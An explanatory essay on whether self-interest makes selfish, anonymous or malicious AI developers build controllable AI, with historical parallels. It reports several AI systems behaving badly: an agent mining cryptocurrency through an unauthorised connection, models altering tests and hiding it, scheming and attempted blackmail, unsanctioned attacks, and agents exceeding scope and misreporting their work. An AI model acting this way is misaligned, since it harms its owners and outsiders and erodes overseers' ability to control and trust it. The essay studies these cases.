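# Which incentives make AI developers build controllable systems, even when the developers are unknown or malicious

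## Who are the unknown and malicious developers, and what must an incentive do to reach them?

An AI developer is anyone who trains an AI model or alters one that somebody else trained. The best-known developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are usually thought to take care for economic reasons. Customers avoid products that fail, accidents damage a firm's reputation, injured people sue, and regulators impose rules. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) concluded that these pressures affect AI companies too, though apparently less strongly than firms in other industries.

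Each of those pressures relies on the developer having a known identity, customers, property, or a reluctance to hurt people, and some developers lack one or more of these. A person who alters a freely downloadable model under a pseudonym has no share price to protect, and someone who builds a tool for fraudsters has already accepted that there will be victims. Whether anything can still push such people to build systems that stay under control depends partly on what "under control" means, because people use "safe" for two different properties.

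### Controllable and harmless

A controllable system does what its developer intends, and the developer can correct or stop it. A harmless system does not injure people outside the developer's organisation, whether by accident or by design.

Controllability is close to what researchers call alignment. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. Controllability as used here also requires an off switch, which neither definition does. The definitions also put no limit on what the developer may want. If the person an AI obeys means to misuse it, better alignment helps that person do so, which *Safeguarding the safeguards* calls the "bad principal problem".

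WormGPT was controllable without being harmless. Its maker sold it in 2023 on a hacking forum, as a chatbot for people whom ChatGPT would refuse. The seller's advertisement, which the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *cybercriminals now touting criminal artificial intelligence* (2023) reproduces, named illegal activity as the purpose. Yet the maker seems to have kept a grip on his product. According to Krebs on Security's *Meet the Brains Behind the Malware-Friendly AI Chat Service ‘WormGPT’* (2023), customers were trying to create ransomware and phishing scams with it, and he responded by adding restrictions. (These accounts establish what the seller offered and what buyers attempted. They do not count victims.)

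The opposite case comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, an AI agent (a model that runs code and uses software tools on its own). During training, a firewall raised alarms about traffic leaving the training servers. The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. When the alarms kept recurring, they compared the times with their training logs and found that the agent was causing the traffic. It had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted some of the developers' processors to mining cryptocurrency. It had not been instructed to do either, and its tasks did not require it. The only harms the report lists fell on the developers, who lost computing power and faced higher bills and legal and reputational exposure. But an agent that can get a connection past its developers' barriers could presumably have used it to harm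 outsiders too.

An incentive can affect one of these properties without affecting the other. ROME's developers had selfish reasons to fix their agent, and they later built training data to discourage this sort of behaviour. WormGPT's maker had a similar selfish interest in a chatbot that worked as he intended, but that interest did not protect the people who received phishing emails.

### Four kinds of developer

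The most familiar developers are publicly known companies that seek profit, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and the Chinese firms Xiaomi and Z.ai. Askell and colleagues analyse such companies as if profit were their only motive. They find this implausible, because companies consist of people who often care about what their products do, but they assume it as a worst case. The assumption is reasonable for an identified company, but a developer that wants to do harm is worse than it allows for.

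Other developers are unidentified, sometimes only briefly and for innocent reasons. On 20 August 2026 a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to models from many providers. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* page said that the provider had chosen to remain anonymous during the preview. NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved* reports that within days Z.ai acknowledged the model as a trial version of its forthcoming GLM-5.3-Flash, released anonymously to collect feedback. Similarly, The Tribune's *Mystery AI model revealed to be Xiaomi's* reports that many observers attributed Hunter Alpha, which appeared on 11 March 2026, to the start-up DeepSeek until Xiaomi claimed it a week later. In both cases users did not know who had developed the model, but OpenRouter presumably did, and the companies intended to take credit for their work.

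Anonymity lasts longer among the people who modify open-weight models. Anyone can download, alter and run the trained parameters of these models, which are the numbers that determine their behaviour. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models with their built-in refusals deliberately removed, published on the sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. At least 1,055 producers made them, and 61% of those producers published only one. Producers published about 89 models a month until a tool that automated the work came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Other users then repackaged each model 2.4 times on average, in formats suited to ordinary computers. One of the three busiest repackagers has since disappeared from the site, along with its models, but copies of its 936 releases still circulate elsewhere.

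It is hard to tell how many of these people mean harm. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on such models and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. It called the rest ambiguous because they could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. A language model classified the applications in a single pass and no human checked its accuracy, so the 25% is a rough figure. The study also didn't try to identify anyone. Some of the accounts carry personal details, and one identified company, Venice.ai, commissioned an uncensored model from a prominent producer and sells access to it. The study left most of these producers unidentified, but a determined investigator might well identify more of them.

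Unknown and malicious developers can get capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, with the gap shrinking, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at several months. In 2023, Guest and colleagues estimated that producing one of the most powerful models cost tens of millions of dollars, while removing most of the safety features from a downloaded language model cost hundreds. The Singapore document describes open-weight models as ones that "resist single-developer control". The company that trained the original cannot recall the copies, although the person running a copy can still switch that copy off, so any claim that an open-weight model is controllable has to specify who can control it.

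A government or company that built an advanced AI in secret would also be unidentified. This case is hypothetical here because there is no source to cite for a project that has remained secret, and any estimate of how many exist is a guess.

Other developers are hostile but care what happens to themselves. WormGPT's maker is the nearest documented example. Krebs on Security traced his pseudonyms through old social media accounts to a young programmer in Portugal, who was happy to talk. The service disappeared on the day the article came out, 8 August 2023. Xataka On's *Cybercriminals Are Selling Unfiltered AI Models* reports that its makers blamed media attention and said their priorities were to stay anonymous and out of legal trouble. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, also reports that the developer cited bad publicity. He doesn't fit the category perfectly, since he was after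 money and told his interviewer that the service was becoming more restrictive. But he had offered a product for hurting people, and he (or he and his partners) withdrew it when the risk became personal. Others have since used the name. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* describes one version that a pseudonymous user posted in February 2025.

The last kind is a developer that is hostile and indifferent to its own survival, such as a group that wants mass destruction and is content to die in it. This kind is hypothetical, since no documented developer of advanced AI fits the description. It belongs on the list because threats against a developer's money, liberty or life would deter it least, and anyone whose argument relies on self-preservation should state that the argument doesn't cover this developer.

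A developer can be hostile or anonymous without being both. WormGPT's maker lost his anonymity in a day, and people with good intentions might run a secret state project.

### Why a selfish developer buys too little safety

Even a developer with no ill will has only a weak incentive to protect strangers. Economists use the term "externality" for harm to people who have no dealings with the party causing it. Askell and her co-authors illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens that might have had faulty brakes. A buyer can refuse to pay for a car with bad brakes, but a pedestrian hit by that car had no part in the sale. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, thinks AI puts most people in the pedestrian's position, with developers and their customers capturing most of the benefit of more capable systems while third parties bear most of the risk.

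Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of losing control of a system from 5% to 1%, and losing control would cost the developer $20bn and everyone else $1,000bn. The measure is worth the amount by which it reduces the expected loss (each loss multiplied by its probability).

| | Loss if control fails | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 1% | Worth of the measure |
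|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $20bn | $1bn | $0.2bn | $0.8bn |
| Everyone else | $1,000bn | $50bn | $10bn | $40bn |
| All together | $1,020bn | $51bn | $10.2bn | $40.8bn |

A developer that counts only its own losses will buy the measure if it costs less than $0.8bn. It will refuse if the price is between $0.8bn and $40.8bn, even though the world as a whole would gain. At $5bn, refusing leaves the developer $4.2bn better off in expectation and everyone else $40bn worse off.

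More generally, if the measure lowers the probability by Δp, and the losses are D for the developer and E for everyone else, it is worth Δp × D to the developer and Δp × (D + E) to everyone combined. The developer's share is D / (D + E), here 20/1,020, or about 2%. Since Δp cancels out, a more effective measure does not raise that share. Lowering the price of the measure would help, as would making the developer bear more of the outside loss. This calculation assumes that the developer knows the probabilities and weighs a gamble by its average result. A firm that would be ruined by a $20bn loss might pay rather more than $0.8bn, and one that underestimates the danger would pay less.

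Making a system somewhat safer can even make matters worse. Guest et al. use the term "dangerous valley" for the range where a system is safe enough that its developer wants to release it but still too dangerous for everyone else. With the same figures, suppose that releasing the system would earn the developer $0.5bn and benefit nobody else. At a 5% risk, the developer expects to lose $1bn and doesn't release it. At 1%, the developer expects to lose only $0.2bn and releases it, which raises the total expected loss from zero to $10.2bn.

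A malicious developer gains satisfaction from other people's losses, which changes the calculation again. Suppose it values each dollar they lose at two cents. An uncontrolled disaster then gives it satisfaction worth $20bn, which exactly offsets its own $20bn loss, so the measure is worth nothing to it. If it also does not mind its own loss, it would refuse the measure even if it were free.

### Five tests for an incentive

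A robust incentive still works when nobody knows who the developer is or can assume that the developer is well-meaning, solvent or cautious. We can use five questions to judge whether an incentive is robust. An incentive that fails on one question may still be well worth having for the developers it does reach. For example, customers can abandon a named company, even if they can't do the same to a pseudonymous developer.

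1. *Does it work without knowing who the developer is?* A lawsuit needs a defendant. An agent that wastes its owner's computing power costs the owner money whether or not anyone else knows the owner's name.

2. *Does it work without goodwill?* Profit-seeking firms provide the mild version of this test. The harsh version is the developer in the last example, who regards the victims' losses as a gain.

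3. *Does it work without solvency?* If $20bn is everything that the developer in the table owns, a court order for another $1,000bn adds nothing to its fear of an accident; lawyers call such a party judgment-proof. Weil points to a similar difficulty when a developer keeps its assets abroad. He adds that the law shields many governments from liability, and that officials respond more to political than to economic pressure.

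4. *Does it work under competition?* Testing takes time and money, and a careful developer may lose business to a careless one. Askell and her co-authors expect this to weaken safety where being first pays. They also acknowledge that it does not always pay, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

5. *Does it work before the harm occurs?* A penalty that arrives afterwards can pass, provided that the developer expects it and fears it while still deciding what to build. Weil's difficult case is a harm too large for any court to enforce full compensation, with no smaller accident beforehand. In earlier work he proposed punitive damages, meaning awards beyond the victim's loss, for near misses that hint at a larger danger. Without a near miss there is no case in which to award them.

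## Does a selfish or malicious developer want an AI it can control?

Judged by those five questions, the most promising incentive is a developer's own desire for an AI that obeys it. This incentive doesn't depend on anyone identifying the developer, suing it or appealing to its conscience, and it exists before any harm occurs.

The argument is that people build an AI to get something, such as profit, power or revenge, and an AI that ignores its instructions won't deliver it. Such an AI may well harm its owner first, because it has access to the owner's computers, money and passwords. So anyone who builds an AI has a reason to invest in control, whatever they plan to do with it. For example, a fraudster, like a bank, needs its AI to send money to the right account.

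The commercial half of this argument is common. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that his company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to corporate buyers, because "Businesses value trust and reliability". The imagined optimists in Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* go further and conclude that "the market takes care of it". Karnofsky rejects their view. Amodei probably does too, since he called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could keep pace, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

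The argument that a malicious developer wants a controllable AI is the same as the argument for a selfish developer, but with a different goal. If the argument holds, it gives us reason to expect controllable systems, but not harmless ones. An obedient AI in hostile hands may be worse for everyone else than a disobedient one.

### What control is worth to the owner

A selfish developer wants some control over its AI, but only up to the point where more control would cost it more than the disobedience does. A wholly disobedient AI is useless, as the argument claims, but developers rarely have to choose between total obedience and none. In an invented example, a cautious agent completes 80% of its tasks and never exceeds its instructions. A persistent agent completes 95% because it keeps trying when blocked, but it exceeds its instructions once in every 1,000 tasks. If a completed task is worth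 $10, the persistent agent earns its owner an extra $1.50 per task on average. A selfish owner will therefore prefer it unless each overstep costs the owner more than $1,500 ($1.50 × 1,000).

The $1,500 leaves out harm to strangers, which is an externality. The argument is stronger for disasters that would kill the developer too, because a selfish developer then fears the same event as everyone else. But the developer is still weighing only one life when about 8 billion are at stake. Suppose a founder would accept a 1% chance of dying in return for an enormous fortune. If the accident would kill everybody, the founder has also accepted an expected 80 million deaths among people who would get none of the fortune.

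Some companies are a partial exception to the rule that a developer counts only its own losses, because they have committed to considering other people's interests too. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, this legal form requires the company to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose.

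It is hard to say how large an exception this is, because a duty to balance interests doesn't specify how much weight to give a stranger's loss. Much depends on the people in charge. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, while the founders will jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. He also thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company, so the filing may understate what its leaders would do.

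### When the developer misjudges the danger

A self-interested developer guards only against the dangers it recognises. Anthropic publicly acknowledges some of them. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the nearly 100 pages of risk factors in the company's prospectus include a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". But companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's leaders privately think these outcomes are.

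Economists can prove that self-interested people take the right amount of care, but only if they are perfectly rational and informed and the courts make them pay for the harm they do. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI developers fall short of this ideal. He expects overconfidence, because the industry is young and full of venture-backed start-ups, and availability bias, the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. He also expects a winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize, and the developer who goes ahead with a risky project may likewise be the one who most underestimated the risk. Trout works for an AI insurer that would gain if people accepted his argument, although he states that it didn't fund the article.

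Even a level-headed developer would struggle to measure a rare failure. If a system fails badly once in every N tasks, its chance of passing 3N tests in a row is (1 − 1/N)^(3N), which is about 5% when N is large. A developer who wants 95% confidence that its system fails less than once in 10 million tasks therefore needs about 30 million consecutive tests without a failure. The tests must also resemble the situations that the system will face later.

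Karnofsky doubts that developers can tell an AI that behaves well from one that behaves well only when somebody is checking. He compares the problem to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while he was hiding his drug use. Good behaviour under human control also doesn't prove much about how an AI would behave if it had the chance to take control itself, and nobody can safely test that. In Karnofsky's story, companies penalise all the misbehaviour they detect, and recorded incidents become rarer. But the penalties also train the systems to avoid detection, so recorded incidents would fall whether or not the systems had become safer.

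Karnofsky presents this story as hypothetical, but there is some real evidence that a developer and an outsider can reach different conclusions about the same system. OpenAI claimed in a safety overview that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, released in September 2026, was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, sometimes after the testers had expressly told it which targets were off limits.

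The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected that the exercise was a simulation. Completing an attack takes skill as well as disobedience, so some of the increase may only mean the newer model is more capable. Still, a developer that relied only on its own tests would have seen more favorable results.

### Customers reward the obedience they can see

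Customers pay for an agent that follows everyday directions, as Amodei told Fortune, and they can switch to a competitor if it doesn't. Trout similarly expects market forces to add a useful incentive for developers to limit small risks and accidents that hurt a product's own buyers. He expects market forces to do much less to prevent catastrophes that harm other people.

This discipline does little to prevent rare failures, even when buyers are the victims. Suppose 100,000 businesses each give an AI 10,000 tasks a year, and it fails seriously once in every 10 million tasks. Each business would see a failure about once every 1,000 years on average, so it has little reason to pay extra for a safer product. Across all the businesses, there would be about 100 failures a year. If each cost a few thousand dollars, insurance could cover them. But if one of them could be a catastrophe, buyers' satisfaction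 would be a very poor measure of the danger.

*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are under "immense pressure" to make their AIs seem reasonable on the surface. An AI with the goals its developer intended and an AI with stranger goals would both be helpful in ordinary use, so only unusual situations can reveal the difference. One of the supplement's examples is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in early 2025 sometimes "passed" programming tests by returning the expected answers or altering the tests instead of writing working code. One user reported that it apologised when caught, then did the same thing where it was harder to spot.

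Another example is an early version of Claude Opus 4, which schemed and deceived testers more than any model they had previously examined. Anthropic reported that extreme actions, such as attempted blackmail, were rare and difficult to elicit in the final version, though still more common than in its earlier models. The supplement treats cases like these as signs of alien drives beneath a pleasant surface. I think that goes further than the evidence, because imperfect but gradually improving training would produce much the same record.

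Either way, Anthropic found the early version's behaviour and reduced it before release, as one would expect from the self-interest argument. The remaining behaviour was too rare for most customers to notice.

### One mistake among many developers

If a single uncontrolled system could do enormous damage, the risk depends on how many developers there are as well as on how likely each one is to get control right. Suppose ten developers have each built an uncontrollable system, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it controllable. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 40%.

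| Number of developers | At least one error, if each has a 1% chance | At least one error, if each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several parties can take a step that affects them all, and each relies on its own judgement. The most optimistic party then in effect decides for everyone. Their analysis assumes that every party wants the common good, so the curse would remain even if all developers were well-meaning.

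Self-interest can make each developer more careful, but each of the ten would have to cut its own chance of error from 5% to about 0.5% to bring the chance that at least one of them errs from 40% back down to 5%.

The 40% also depends on the errors being independent. If all ten developers relied on the same faulty test, the chance of any error would stay at 5%, but an error would mean that all ten released uncontrollable systems. Real developers share many of their methods, so the chance that at least one of ten makes an error is probably between 5% and 40%. They don't always reach the same verdict, though. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. The two companies were judging different models, so both may have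 been right.

A developer can weaken the curse by treating other developers' caution as evidence. If nine competent rivals have looked at a similar system and held back, the tenth should suspect that it has missed something. Even a secret developer can do this when its rivals publish their reasons, but they can't warn it directly if they don't know about its project.

### What developers spend on control

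Spending on control would be a good measure of how much developers want it, but the available figures don't separate it from spending on capability. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95bn on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, equal to 55% of its revenue. That total covers both developing models and running them for customers, with no separate amount for safety.

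*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* instead looks at what the companies publish. It finds that safety's share of research output has risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen steadily at Anthropic. The fall may not mean that Anthropic does proportionally less safety research, since its capabilities staff may have begun to publish more. Publications are also a poor measure of spending, because a short paper can come from a very expensive experiment.

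The cost of control may not be cleanly separable from the cost of developing a commercial product, because training an agent to follow directions makes it both easier to control and easier to sell.

Developers also accept delays for the sake of control. OpenAI paused a large training run until new safety and security requirements were in place. It restarted the run on 28 August 2026 but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

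### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest recent case of a developer giving something up for control is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it had scrapped the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (*OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Otago Daily Times). The model also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

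According to CNA's summary of the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal's report didn't name.

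GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved in ways customers would like. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is finished. Jain told the Journal that it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." OpenAI had roughly a choice between the cautious agent and the persistent one, and it turned down the persistent one.

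This fits the self-interest argument. An agent that exceeds its task and then misreports what it did is a nuisance to its customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold the model even without outside scrutiny.

But OpenAI was under public scrutiny. Its agents had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, and another of its models had accessed an Australian health database. Unauthorised access to computers is a crime in many countries, so a further incident could have brought legal trouble as well as bad publicity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed calls for slower development weeks earlier, and the company was expected to sell shares to the public. Any of these pressures might have been decisive, and we can't tell from a single case which one was.

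OpenAI also sacrificed fairly little. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks later than an October launch would have been. A delay that short is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if keeping control meant losing a year, or its place among the leading companies. And OpenAI cancelled only the release. It went on refining the underlying model, so any danger that the model posed inside the company didn't end with the announcement.

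An unknown developer would feel only the private pressures. ROME, the agent that diverted its developers' processors to mining cryptocurrency, is somewhat better evidence of how those pressures work, because the developers bore the losses and apparently began investigating before any outsider noticed. But they published the incident under their own names, which a secretive or hostile developer would be unlikely to do. A secret developer would have no reason to announce that it had shelved a disobedient AI, and even less reason to announce that it had continued with one, so the known cases come mostly from developers with a reputation to protect.

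## Have secretive and hostile actors paid to control other dangerous technologies?

Secret programmes from earlier decades are easier to study than secret AI projects, because governments have declassified files, insiders have talked and soldiers have captured documents. This section uses four histories to test whether secretive or hostile actors devote resources to control: nuclear weapons, biological weapons, state malware, and armed groups, whose leaders have to control people rather than machines.

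### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code from a higher authority. The lock makes the weapon more controllable, but no less destructive once unlocked.

American presidents claimed the sole right to order a nuclear attack long before they could enforce it. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) dates the written policy to 1948. When John F. Kennedy took office in 1961, the United States kept roughly 3,000 nuclear weapons in Europe, and few had locks. Little prevented officers from Turkey, Italy, Germany and other allies from using them without American approval, according to the journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted in the blog post *The Truths Behind 'Dr. Strangelove'*.

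Kennedy acted on a report from members of a congressional committee who had visited 15 weapons sites in eight countries, without waiting for an unauthorised explosion. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to NATO allies in Europe until there were plans to install locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons were already safe enough given what the military needed to do with them. The locks were originally called "prescribed action links", but officials changed "prescribed" to "permissive", which sounded less restrictive, hoping to appease the military.

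Kennedy's order of June 1962, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), covered every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those that American troops held. An attached paper by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible purposes for the locks:

- to stop a lone "psychotic" from using a weapon
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control
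- to prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle
- to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably achieve the first and deter the third, but that the fourth needed more research. All four concern someone other than the president making the decision, so none would protect anybody from an attack the president had ordered.

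Wiesner considered the cost relatively small. He also reassured Kennedy that officials could, if necessary, restore the existing level of readiness by giving the combination to the American custodian in the field. Doing so would also reduce control to its existing level, because the lock would do little to restrain a custodian who had the code.

Something similar happened with Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. In *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), the Department of Defense put off a decision on locks until officials had considered a feasibility report. The missiles eventually got a panel that required a code, but according to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, the code was eight zeros until 1977 and every crew knew it. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Blair writes that Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, was shocked when Blair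 raised the matter with him.

The Air Force has told Congress that crews never used such a code. In his reply, Blair (2015) cites a 1973 manual that gives zeros as the normal setting, and a launch checklist with no step for entering anything else. The manual alone doesn't settle the matter, because the wartime setting could have been different. The Air Force's own history is stronger evidence. It records that in 1977 Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, needed to remove the enabling code from the launch centres, so the code must have been there before.

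Strategic Air Command went without a real lock for about 15 years, and it installed one largely to save money. It wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, so it decided to let one of the two officers in a launch centre sleep during a shift. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other, and the lock compensated by requiring a code from outside. The Navy's submarine-launched missiles had no comparable locks throughout the Cold War.

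Kennedy wanted control over nuclear weapons, but the military services, which the controls would inconvenience, valued readiness more. This is a problem for an argument that treats "the developer" as one person. Secrecy also made it harder for Kennedy to check on the services. In a review of Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) writes that even presidents and defense secretaries often didn't know how large and varied the dangers were.

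There is less evidence about other countries. Blair's 1993 book *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* argued that Soviet leaders eventually had tighter technical control over their weapons than American leaders did. They did not yet have that control in October 1962, when Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes that their officers could have fired without a code from Moscow.

Pakistani officials say that their weapons have code locks too, but outsiders can't verify this. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100m helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, but had decided against sharing its own locks. The Pakistanis worried that American equipment might contain a hidden off switch. A secretive actor may therefore want control over its weapons but still refuse the best available help, for fear that the helper could take that control.

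### Biological weapons and the Sverdlovsk release

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defensive work, such as immunisation. His public explanation was that the weapons' effects would be massive, unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable. This looks like a clear case of a government giving up a technology because it couldn't control it.

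Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that secret American field trials had already shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale. It argues that Nixon wanted to persuade other countries that the weapons had little military use, because American planners feared that poorer enemies would adopt them as a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. On this account, the claim that the weapons were unreliable was partly meant to discourage other countries from acquiring them.

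The historian Susan Wright suggests another motive. Critics were attacking American use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and Nixon could partly satisfy them by giving up the weapons with the least military use while keeping the chemicals he was using. The two accounts disagree about how useful biological weapons were, though a very deadly weapon can still be a poor choice for a country with nuclear missiles. In both accounts, the United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons.

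The Soviet Union also had nuclear missiles, and its scientists worked with the same diseases. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. This suggests that the weapons' unpredictability was not enough to make every self-interested government give them up, even when a treaty offered a reason to stop. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the American renunciation was a trick.

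In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records, but two local pathologists hid some of their notes and samples. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, acknowledged that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson mapped the victims' movements and reported in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

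The people running the plant knew what it contained, but the residents, who suffered most of the harm, didn't. Residents who don't know about a danger can't move away, complain or ask for compensation. Secrecy removed most of the outside pressure that might have made the plant safer beforehand, and limited the political damage afterwards.

According to Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard*, the accident led the leadership to order the work at Sverdlovsk moved to a remote site in Kazakhstan. That reduced the number of people nearby, but the programme continued for more than a decade.

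### State malware

Malicious software can spread between computers without further orders, so its makers have to decide on any limits before they release it. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it, though neither government has admitted it.

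Whoever made Stuxnet tried to limit its damage. It sabotaged only equipment that matched its intended target, and it had an expiry date. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, told Smithsonian magazine that it seemed to him as if lawyers in Washington had supervised it.

The restrictions on damage worked better than the restrictions on spread. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, around 60% of them in Iran. There are no confirmed reports of wrecked machinery outside Natanz, but the owners of the other computers had to clean them up. The spread also made a secret operation easier to discover, so the makers would have had a selfish reason for the limits even if no lawyer had asked for them.

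NotPetya was not similarly restrained. In June 2017 it crippled businesses and government offices in Ukraine, then spread around the world. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, and that many private security experts had already reached the same conclusion. The White House called the attack reckless and indiscriminate. Fortune (2018) reports that Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had been infected too. That is weak evidence of innocence, since malware that spreads indiscriminately can easily infect computers in the country that released it.

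The usual estimate of the damage is $10bn, which also comes from the White House. Some of the largest victims gave their own figures:

| Company | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| Merck (pharmaceuticals) | $870m |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400m |
| Saint-Gobain (construction) | $384m |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300m |
| Mondelēz (food) | $188m |
| Reckitt Benckiser (household goods) | $129m |

These add up to about $2.3bn, so most of the $10bn rests on the official estimate. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) also cites the security company ESET as saying that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. That is hard to reconcile with the $10bn, because it would leave only $2bn for the rest of the world, less than these six multinationals lost. ESET may have been counting infected computers rather than money.

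It isn't clear that NotPetya's makers lost control of it. They may have intended to punish any company that did business in Ukraine, or they may not have cared how far it spread. They don't seem to have been after money. Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)* describes the ransom demand as a cover and says that, a week after the attack, it had brought in only about $10,000.

Minárik also records no publicly known measures against Russia by the victims beyond blaming it, but the United States cited the attack when it imposed sanctions in March 2018, and in October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over it and other operations. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, though, and these penalties look small beside even the $2.3bn. An actor that expects such small penalties for harming strangers has little reason to spend time on limits.

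### Leaders of armed groups

In *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, Jacob Shapiro argues that leaders of armed groups, who need other people to carry out the violence, have to choose between control and secrecy. To control their followers, they need reports, accounts and regular communication, all of which can help the police find them. Shapiro draws on more than a hundred terrorists' autobiographies and on internal documents from al-Qaeda in Iraq, and he traces the dilemma back to the 1880s.

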